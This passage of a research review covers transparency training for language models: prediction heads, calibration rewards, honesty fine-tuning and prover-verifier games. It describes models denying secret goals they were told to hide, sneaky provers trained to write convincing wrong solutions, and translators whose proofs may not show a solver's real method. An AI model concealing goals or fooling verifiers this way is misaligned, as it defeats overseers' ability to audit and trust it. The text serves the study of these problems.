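Studies that add a head to a finished model are closer to transparency training. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) developed *Medusa* to make language models generate text faster. A language model normally produces one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *Medusa* adds heads that use the model's last layer of activations to predict several tokens further ahead, and the model then checks those predictions together. The group trained the heads on Vicuna-7B, a chat model, in three ways, and GPT-4 scored the resulting answers from 0 to 10.

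| Training | Answer quality | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.17 | – |
| Heads only, frozen backbone | 6.23 | 2.18× |
| Heads and backbone together, simple method | 5.925 | not reported |
| Heads and backbone together, staged method | 6.18 | 2.83× |

The frozen model's weights never changed, so its gain of 0.06 probably comes from noise in the scoring or from the way the system accepts guesses. The drop under simple joint training is about four times as large. The staged method avoided that drop, and its greater speed-up shows that it produced better heads than freezing did. It keeps the ordinary language-model loss in the sum, uses separate learning rates for the heads and the backbone, and trains the heads alone first. Cai and colleagues train the heads first because untrained heads have a large loss, which produces large gradients that may distort the backbone.

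They took that idea from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, who studied image classifiers that learn one new task. The work doesn't measure negative transfer between two tasks learned together, but it explains how a new head can damage a good backbone. A small version of their argument fits the lender's network. Suppose the backbone computes one feature:

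feature = 3 × missed card payments + 3 × missed loan payments

Engineers add a head that multiplies this feature by a weight v, which starts at zero. The correct output is 20 for each missed payment of either kind, but the training data includes only missed card payments. With a frozen backbone, v rises to 20/3, and the head gives the correct output for both kinds.

If the backbone can change too, v and the card weight rise together. With very small gradient steps, the difference between their squares stays at its starting value, 3² − 0² = 9. Training ends with a card weight of 5 and v at 4, which keeps that difference at 9. The output for a missed card payment is then 4 × 5 = 20, so the training loss is zero. The loan weight is still 3, because no training example produced a gradient for it, so the output for a missed loan payment is 4 × 3 = 12. The lending decision uses the same feature,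 so it now gives more weight to missed card payments too, unless the main loss prevents this.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. On test images like the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for training only the head on a frozen backbone. On ten sets of less familiar images, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3%, compared with 66.2% for the frozen backbone. Training the head first and then the whole network did best on both, averaging 85.7% and 68.9%. In the animal-recognition data, this order also moved the backbone's features about a twentieth as far as full fine-tuning did.

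The advantage of freezing depends on good initial features and on test images that differ substantially from the training images. On a test set that closely copied the original one, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the frozen backbone scored 82.7%. Fine-tuning also did better on unfamiliar images when the initial features were weaker. Testing transparency training only on familiar questions could still miss serious damage, because with good initial features, full fine-tuning did better on familiar images but worse on unfamiliar ones.

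Freezing the backbone failed for the robot model that Driess and colleagues studied, but the robot became worse at following instructions when the action module's gradients could reach the backbone. In one example, π0, an existing robot model trained this way, was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the group's own method to clear a table similarly well. The group's method blocks the action module's gradients but also trains the backbone to predict actions as tokens, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of blocking them.

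Joint training did not always cause this interference. Without a block, it worked well for table clearing when the data came from one type of robot. Mixing in ordinary image-and-text data also helped the jointly trained model follow instructions. The group attributes the damage to the module's random initial weights. A design that reused the backbone's weights to generate actions, adding few new ones, followed instructions better than π0, which supports this explanation.

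Unlike the robot's action module, *Medusa*'s heads worked on a frozen backbone, because a language model's activations already contain information about later words. The activations should usually contain the information needed for self-explanation too, since whatever decided the answer must have passed through them at some point, but a small head may be unable to extract it. They are less certain to contain the information needed to estimate confidence, because a model can be wrong without any internal sign of it.

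One version of *Medusa* is especially close to transparency training because the heads' targets depended on the model. When the original training data was unavailable, *Medusa* had the model write its own text and trained the heads to predict it. Training the backbone on this text made its answers worse, even without any heads. *Medusa* therefore trained the backbone to match the original model's full probabilities, using a LoRA adapter to avoid keeping a second copy of the model. Two models trained this way scored within 0.07 points of their originals. But the original model wrote all the text beforehand, so the targets stayed fixed during training, whereas the target for a report on the current model can change with every step.

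*How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) also found that staged training helped. It studied networks with heads at several depths, which can stop early on easy inputs. Training everything together from the start gave suboptimal results, as did training the heads separately. The paper proposes training the backbone first and then the whole network. This suggests that staged training is a promising third option for transparency training, alongside freezing the backbone and training everything jointly from the start.

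### Language models and scale

Recent results for large language models are mixed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found little apparent interference from training on an equal mix of six kinds of reasoning problem. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that mixed training did clearly worse than separate training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, with a smaller gap in coding. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics helps with puzzles but often makes coding worse. These studies use different combinations of tasks, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

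The order of training can matter too. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), a model that learned mathematics before chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. When the order was reversed, the loss in mathematics was 1.3 points. Adding reports after the main training might therefore give a different result from training both together, even with the same data.

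Average scores can also hide changes in which questions a model answers correctly. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several domains with one trained only on mathematics, giving each model 64 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The mixed model did better on 16 problems and worse on 11, for a small overall gain. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since if both models solve a problem half the time, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about nine percentage points. But the result resembles the behavioural drift in the lender example.

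*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models by identifying the components that mattered to each task in 24 pairs, then fine-tuning the model on one task and testing it on the other. Performance on the second task generally fell, and fell further when the tasks shared more components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning prevented part of the drop, which is evidence that sharing contributed to it. This is a concern for transparency because a faithful explanation may need to draw on the same components that produced the answer. Reading a component does not require changing it, though, so the overlap is a problem mainly when training can alter the shared weights.

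Some evidence suggests that learning tasks together does less harm in larger models. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training runs on models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and found that adding languages harmed each language less as models grew. Extra prediction heads show a similar pattern. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) trained models from the start to predict several tokens ahead, and found this more useful in larger models, even with the total number of parameters held equal. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) notes that major training runs have used multi-token prediction, but that it has limited benefit for small models. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025), a more detailed prediction target improved larger models and made smaller ones worse, perhaps because the smaller ones already fit their data poorly.

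Other results show no steady improvement with model size. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) fine-tuned models on one task or language and tested them on others. The rate of harm varied only mildly with size and was highest in medium-sized models. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others. This interference was more severe in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

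Most of the favourable evidence comes from training models from scratch, while the unfavourable evidence comes from changing finished ones. Extra capacity may help a model learn several tasks together during initial training, but may not protect what it has already learned from later updates. Developers often add transparency objectives to finished models, so they shouldn't assume that scale will prevent other tasks from getting worse. These experiments also measure performance, which is weak evidence of how much a model has changed internally.

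## Confidence reports and honesty heads

Of the transparency objectives, confidence training has the most directly measured effect on the main task. Some designs have the model write its confidence as part of its answer, while others add a head that calculates it from the model's activations.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Researchers usually measure it with expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. They sort answers by stated confidence into bins, often ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

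Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 for 60 of them and gets 45 of those right (75%). It states 0.6 for the other 40 and gets 22 right (55%).

ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.11

Confidence reports can have a low ECE without helping anyone decide which answers to doubt. This model got 67 answers right, so if it had stated 0.67 every time, its ECE would have been zero. Studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Stating 0.67 every time would give an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, while the model's actual reports give 0.61.

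Honesty about confidence is easier to test than other kinds of honesty because a program can grade thousands of answers and compare the results with the stated probabilities. To test whether a model has admitted a hidden motive or a shortcut, someone has to know that it was there.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that a confidence score can be good without describing the model's computation. They trained language models on graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. In another experiment, they kept the original grades but replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one, so a model could learn only which questions tended to cause errors. That model still did about as well as a small network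 that read the answering model's activations, although a model trained on the real answers did much better. A good score can therefore come from a different model, or depend partly on the difficulty of the question.

### The claimed conflict

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Usually the model is rewarded only for a correct answer. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, this way. They found that its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it got fewer than half of them right.

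One remedy is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the name that Damani and colleagues give to training on c − (q − c)², the reward described earlier. Ma's group argues that combining the two goals like this creates a fundamental conflict. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to that response. A is the model's average accuracy and C its average confidence. The argument assumes that the model is over-confident, so C is greater than A, and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance of R and φ is positive. For squared calibration error, (C − A)², their result is

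accuracy gradient · calibration gradient = −2(C − A) × Cov(R, φ)

The dot product uses the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities of the model's responses, not by how far the weights move. Both factors are positive under the assumptions, so the result is negative. The idea is that calibration training makes confident responses less likely, and those responses are disproportionately correct.

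However, the proof omits part of the gradient. Ma and colleagues define the calibration error as depending on both C and A, and both change as the model trains. In the detailed proof in their appendix, they differentiate only with respect to C, as if accuracy were a fixed target. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, includes the missing term:

accuracy gradient · calibration gradient = 2(C − A) × [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

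Since R is either 0 or 1, the bracket equals A(1 − A) × [1 − (average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong)]. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot differ by more than 1. The bracket is therefore never negative, and the claimed conflict does not arise.

For example, if a model is right 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong, its overall confidence is 0.91, which is 0.31 too high. The variance of R is 0.24 and the covariance is 0.024. Ma's formula gives −0.015, a slight conflict, while the full formula gives +0.134. An over-confident model can reduce the gap by lowering its confidence or by getting more answers right, and Ma's formula omits the term for the second option.

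Accuracy and calibration could still conflict in practice, because both formulas assume that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. A real network uses the same weights for all its responses, so the dot product could have either sign. Ma's group tracked the size of the gradients during training but did not report the angle between them, which would have tested this directly. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration improved together stably on two smaller Qwen models, which also suggests that the conflict is not inevitable.

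### Separate rewards for separate tokens

Ma's group designed DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) to avoid the conflict. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. One reward depends on whether the answer is correct, and another on how close the confidence is to a target. The target is the average of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the accuracy of the group of eight answers. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. A mask applies the answer reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens.

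The table shows results for DCPO, GRPO, RLCR and CCGSPG, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. CCGSPG builds calibration into the training objective using the probability the model assigns to its own response.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy, % | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | stated | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| GRPO | token probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 |
| GRPO | stated | 57.4 | 0.372 |
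| CCGSPG | token probabilities | 57.6 | 0.230 |
| RLCR | stated | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | stated | 60.8 | 0.128 |

DCPO matched the accuracy of GRPO, and was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR and 3.2 points more accurate than CCGSPG. The fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 is measured from the untrained model's stated confidence. RLCR reduced ECE by nearly as much, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is accuracy. Results were similar in code generation, where GRPO averaged 51.4%, DCPO 51.5% and RLCR 48.2%.

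The table also shows that asking for a confidence in the prompt lowered GRPO's score by three points. GRPO's training had included no such requests, whereas RLCR's and DCPO's had. When both are asked for a confidence, RLCR scores only 0.9 points below GRPO. This comparison is a better test of what the calibration reward did to the weights, though a developer who never wanted a confidence report would use GRPO's higher score, without the request, as the baseline.

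The mask separates the rewards so that the model cannot earn a better confidence reward by changing its answers, for example by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero. However, the same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the confidence, and the model computes its confidence from the activations of the other two. Training on the confidence tokens can therefore change how the model solves the next problem. Ma and colleagues argue that DCPO leaves the answering policy unchanged, but this assumes that training can adjust the confidence policy independently.

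Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that changing the reward for confidence reports can also affect the accuracy of the answers. They varied the confidence target from the correctness of the individual answer to the accuracy of the whole group of answers. This directly changed only the reward on the confidence tokens, yet accuracy in mathematics ranged from 58.7% to 61.1% across the targets. Some of this difference may be noise, but Ma and colleagues attribute it to the choice of target.

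*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. Its method, CREDO, has the model write an answer and then an analysis of its confidence. CREDO calculates the confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens and trains this value directly towards a target. A separate reward applies only to the text of the analysis. Removing that reward lowered accuracy in mathematics from 75.3% to 69.6%, even though the answer comes before the analysis. Each figure comes from one training run, but the drop is several times the variation the group saw between runs of other methods. In this case, rewarding the analysis also improved the answers through the shared weights, so a masked reward's effect on other text isn't always harmful.

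### Whether RLCR reduces accuracy

Damani and colleagues reported almost no loss of accuracy in their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. Fan's group and Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, later repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Plain RL" means reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers.

| Study and test | Plain RL | Plain RL, asked for a confidence | RLCR | DCPO |
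|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, multi-step questions | – | 63.0 | 62.1 | – |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | – | 72.9 | 72.7 | – |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 60.8 |
| Ni and colleagues, mathematics | 63.8 | 60.2 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | – | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | – | 58.1 | 55.3 | 57.6 |

RLCR did worse than plain RL in every row, by 0.2 to 6.3 points when both models had to state a confidence. Fan's figures are averages of three runs, and both of RLCR's gaps there are slightly less than twice their combined uncertainty. DCPO did better than RLCR wherever researchers tested both, but Ni's group did not reproduce the finding that DCPO matches plain RL. Each group proposed its own method and used the others as baselines, so uneven tuning could explain some of the differences.

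There is also a theoretical argument that RLCR should not reduce accuracy. Damani's group proves that the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true probability. If this probability is p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. The result depends on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, the model can do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which would earn 0, than by giving an answer with a 50% chance of being right, which would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

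However, a reward can have the right maximum and still provide a weak incentive to reach it. At a fixed confidence q, RLCR gives a right answer 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 when the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.2 when it states 0.1. At a confidence of zero, right and wrong answers both earn nothing, so if the model states zero for every response in a group, it learns nothing from finding the right answer. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which can strengthen a small incentive but has no effect when all the rewards are equal.

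If this is what reduces accuracy, the losses should be concentrated on hard problems, where confidence is low. Ma's results fit this. Compared with a GRPO-trained model asked for a confidence, RLCR scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on the three easier benchmarks, and 7.2 and 4.2 points lower on the two problem sets from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Ni and colleagues' results fit less well, because RLCR lost 10.5 points on an easier competition too. They did find that, on another competition, RLCR put more than 99% of its confidences in the lowest or highest bin. They also saw accuracy decline as calibration improved during training, which a weak incentive alone would not explain.

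The mechanism is therefore only a partial explanation, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives conditions under which a reward encourages both goals, but notes that a trade-off may be necessary when a model has limited capacity or is hard to optimize. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out another obstacle, which is that training on stated confidences learns only from the values the model happens to produce, so a model that never states 0.3 gets no feedback on when 0.3 would be right.

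In one of Damani's experiments, the loss of accuracy appeared mainly outside mathematics, the subject of the training. This version of RLCR began with supervised training on 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty written by another model. It had the best calibration in mathematics, and its accuracy there was 72.2%, close to plain RL's 72.9%. On other subjects, its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for plain RL, 50.9% for ordinary RLCR and 47.8% for the untrained model. The researchers suggest that the supervised stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

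### Training a model to admit faults

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to admit when it had answered a question wrongly. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, uses 385 school-level questions. Each question appears twice in the training data, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and each time the user then asks whether the answer was true. The model learns to reply honestly in both cases, but it also learns to produce the answers themselves, including the wrong ones.

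They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it not to reveal the goal. The original model always denied having one. After training, its admissions identified the runs with a secret goal with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean catching every case with no false alarms. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

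Li and colleagues measured the model's main behaviour before and after training. They found no significant change on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge, though the trained model tended to give short answers and needed a prompt to reason step by step. It was about as successful as before at completing its secret goals. But when instructions from the developer and the user conflicted, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%.

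That drift complicates the main result, because the instruction to keep the goal secret came from the developer. A model that follows such instructions less often will reveal more secrets without being any more honest. The researchers think this probably contributed to the result but was not its main cause. They traced the drift to the training on wrong answers. When they trained the model only on the admissions, it followed developers' instructions at a high rate but revealed no details of its secret goals on any task. So the training on wrong answers, which changed the model's main behaviour, was also necessary for most of the honesty.

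Another experiment used hard questions that the model consistently and confidently got wrong. Training it to label those answers false, which was accurate, largely eliminated its later admissions of secret goals. Training it to label them true, which matched what it apparently believed, restored much of the effect. Factually correct labels can therefore be poor training for honesty if they contradict the model's beliefs.

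An auditor learns less from even a successful admission than they would from a description of the computation. The secret goal was in the model's instructions, and the model reported this goal whether or not it had achieved it. Li and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to goals a model acquires through training, which it might be unable to put into words.

They also tried leaving the working model unchanged and using the trained copy only to answer questions about the original's transcripts. The F1 score fell from 0.98 to 0.90, and the copy was more easily misled when its instructions included an innocent cover story. Dietz and colleagues discuss OpenAI's confession training, which raises the same question of whether to train honesty into the working model. One alternative is an honest persona that developers switch on only for the report.

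### Frozen features and tuned weights

Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways of predicting whether answers are correct, one that keeps the model frozen and two that train it with a LoRA adapter. The first is a probe, a small network that reads the frozen model's last-layer activations. The second adds the adapter to the probe, so training can also change those activations. The third uses the adapter without the probe, asking the model whether the answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They trained all three on about 20,000 graded answers, using six models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families.

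The probe alone beat simple prompting on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, good results required training through the model, and the version prompted with a question in words did best. This suggests that the frozen activations lacked some of the relevant information in a form the probe could use, as can happen with any head behind a stop-gradient. For training the adapter, 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000.

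The adapters also needed a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Adding it reduced the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC changed much less, from 70.2% to 71.6%. Such a penalty can therefore improve the confidence report as well as protect the main task, perhaps because it discourages the adapter from overfitting to the graded answers.

In Kapoor and colleagues' main experiment, the original model answered the questions and the tuned version only judged the answers, so tuning could not change the answers users received. The results show that tuning improves the confidence reports, but not whether the tuned weights became better or worse at answering questions, or whether one set of weights could do both jobs without getting worse at either. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model, but expect it to be hard to train because the right confidence changes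 as the model learns.

More recent evidence is more favorable to designs that leave the answering weights unchanged. Ma's group tested a small network that estimated confidence from GRPO's token probabilities. Its ECE was no better than 0.271, which they took as evidence that adding calibration afterwards is insufficient. Ni and colleagues instead gave a small network the final-layer activations, both from the last token and averaged over the whole response. They trained it on answers saved from every stage of reinforcement learning, without passing gradients to the language model. In mathematics, it achieved an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, better than RLCR and DCPO on both measures, while accuracy stayed at 63.8%, the same as with plain RL. A similar network trained only on the finished model's answers had an ECE of 0.120. The choice of inputs and training answers for the small network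 may therefore explain part of the apparent need to tune the language model.

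## Legible reasoning and its cost in accuracy

A small network can estimate confidence from a model's activations without changing how the model answers. Written reasoning is harder to separate from the main task because each step becomes input for the next. For example, a model that writes 3 × 42 = 126 on one line can add to the 126 on the next. Training a model to write more readable steps may therefore change the reasoning it relies on.

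Training for accuracy alone doesn't keep a model's reasoning readable either. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and late in training its solutions were mostly unintelligible. People who checked the solutions became slower and less accurate. An otherwise identical model trained without any transparency objective would therefore lose readable reasoning too.

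### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner's group tried to keep solutions readable with a game between two language models. The prover is a large model that writes a solution ending in an answer. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. In the helpful role, training rewards right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it rewards wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round has three stages:

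1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions from earlier provers, and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning, on different problems, and takes each role half the time.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. The new solutions then join the verifier's training data.

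Both models go back to their original weights at the start of each round, so only the verifier's training data carries over.

The game is meant to have two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds as well as possible, is in equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes provers that can match any problem to any solution. Real networks can't, so the experiments could only approximate the two properties.

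The reward that worked best also departs from the theory. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and each solution's relative score is its verifier score minus the batch average. Any solution below the average receives a reward of −1. For a solution above the average, a helpful prover gains the relative score if the solution is right and loses that amount if it is wrong. The table shows the rewards for an invented batch of four solutions.

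| Helpful prover's solution | Verifier's score | Relative score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, very convincing | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing solution earns less than a wrong but fairly convincing one, whereas the theory requires every correct solution to earn more than every wrong one. The group also tested a reward that put correctness first, but under that reward the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the role without learning to check the mathematics. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a reward that the game needed in order to work.

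Sharing weights between the helpful and sneaky provers may also have reduced accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this is why the helpful prover got worse towards the end of each round. If so, part of the loss in accuracy comes from training the network to give wrong answers rather than from training it to write clearly.

The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read.

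### Human checkers and the legibility tax

To test whether solutions written for a small verifier are also easy for people to check, the group hired 75 contractors, who made about 16,000 judgements of whether a solution was correct, with 45 seconds for each. The contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and it solved far more problems than that model. In a smaller pilot, sneaky solutions from later rounds were harder to catch, but the group warns that learning or fatigue among the judges may have affected that result.

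The main test left out the roughly one-third of problems in each round that a prover always got right or always got wrong. The result therefore applies to problems near the limit of the model's ability, where checking is most useful.

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026) give their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner's group calls such a gap a legibility tax, a term it credits to a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, one of its members.

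The 20 points are a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible. The correctness-only model trained for up to 8,000 steps, while the helpful prover started afresh each round and stopped when the sneaky prover caught up. The researchers didn't tune every setting thoroughly, and they note that they could have stopped the correctness-only model earlier, when it was less accurate but its solutions were easier to read. They also think their design may exaggerate the loss, because the model has to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They propose letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification.

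### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and then fixed its weights. A second model, the translator, takes the problem and the solver's working and writes a solution that is easier to check. The solver and translator both start from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier is Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee used 16,000 school mathematics problems for training, half for the verifier and half for the other two models.

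Kim and Lee had to change the game because a translator can't control whether the solver is right. Their version of completeness requires the verifier to accept every proof whose answer is correct, but no longer requires every answer to be correct. The translator has a faithful role, in which it must give the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. They prove that this game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts all correct proofs and no incorrect ones.

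When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator still has to keep the wrong answer. The practical reward then penalizes an above-average verifier score by one point for each standard deviation above the average, which should discourage persuasive proofs of wrong answers. However, any below-average score gets a flat penalty of 2 points. The translator makes four attempts at each problem, and one score among four can't be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above their average, so even the most convincing proof of a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than an unconvincing one. A proof that scores just above the average gets the smallest penalty.

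The group tested every system on the same 1,024 problems.

| System | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Joint prover, after Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3 |

The translator's answer matched the solver's on 99.8% of the problems, so the two differed on about two problems, and adding the translator lowered the score by about one problem. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. But the result shows that a separate translator can avoid the legibility tax almost completely.

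The joint prover's score is weaker evidence that training for both goals at once causes the tax. The two-model system can write up to 2,048 tokens of working and then up to 2,048 tokens of proof, while the joint prover had to find the answer within the proof itself. Kim and Lee accept that this lack of room to reason first could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also stopped the joint game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, whereas their own game ran for eight. A fairer test would start the joint prover from the trained solver's weights and give it private working space before the proof.

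The models were also small and old, and nobody measured whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and they give one example. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and gets 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes down 42 and 126 and then gives the answer 168, without showing the addition.

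The sneaky translator's final proof has the same two steps and differs only in its answer, 126, which is wrong but seems to follow more directly from the last line. A careful reader could still catch the error, but would have to do the missing addition. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether all the reasoning needed for the answer is there. The faithful translation is easy to follow but lacks coverage. One example can't show how common this is, but a reward for convincing a small verifier doesn't favor keeping a step if the verifier is just as convinced without it.

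### Matching answers and matching reasoning

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker standard than requiring the translation to match the computation that produced the answer. They instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score. A translator could therefore replace the solver's method with a cleaner one without lowering its reward.

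Suppose the solver simplifies 16/64 by deleting the 6 from the top and the bottom, which happens to give the right answer, 1/4. The translator instead divides both numbers by 16 and also gets 1/4. Its proof is valid, so a reader who checks it can accept the answer. But the same solver would delete the 7s from 17/74 and get 1/4 again, which is wrong. The reader couldn't foresee this error from the translator's proof, because the proof doesn't show the solver's method.

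Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An operator deciding whether to accept one answer can rely on any valid proof, even if it isn't the solver's. But an auditor who wants to predict where the solver will fail needs the solver's own method, and a better proof may make a bad method harder to notice. The problem could grow as solvers improve. Kirchner and colleagues found that training for correctness made solutions unintelligible, and a translator that can't follow the solver's working would have to invent a proof to earn its reward.

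Of the four kinds of distortion, freezing the solver prevents internal change, and copying its answer almost eliminates accuracy loss and drift. The fourth, misdescription, is still possible. One way to test for it would be to collect problems that the solver gets right by a bad method and count how many translations show that method. Another would be to change one step of the solver's working, keep the answer the same, and check whether the translation changes. Other designs with a frozen main model need similar tests.

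Even a perfect translation of the solver's text might not describe its computation. For example, the solver might settle on an answer early and then write steps that look like a derivation.

### Readable steps and influential steps

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can tell from the text which steps of a solution influenced the answer. They measure a step's importance by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

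advantage = chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance before it

To estimate these chances, they restart the model 50 times from each point in its solution and count how often it reaches the same final answer. In a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check, in sentences that look equally important on the page. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in one point's coordinates, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

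The group generated 1,800 solutions to competition and school mathematics problems with each of three Qwen3 models. They call a step consequential if they can be at least 95% sure that it raised or lowered the chance by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in solutions from the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Language models without special training judged the steps poorly, and even the best scored a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise.

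The group then trained the judges on examples with measured advantages. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in their top 0.5% were consequential, close to the practical maximum of a little over 60% set by noise. In solutions that ended in a right answer, the figure was only 8–16%, out of a possible 72%. The text therefore gave judges little help in finding the steps that led to a correct answer, which a reader would most like to find. The difference may be partly because wrong answers often appeared suddenly at the very end, which is easy to spot.

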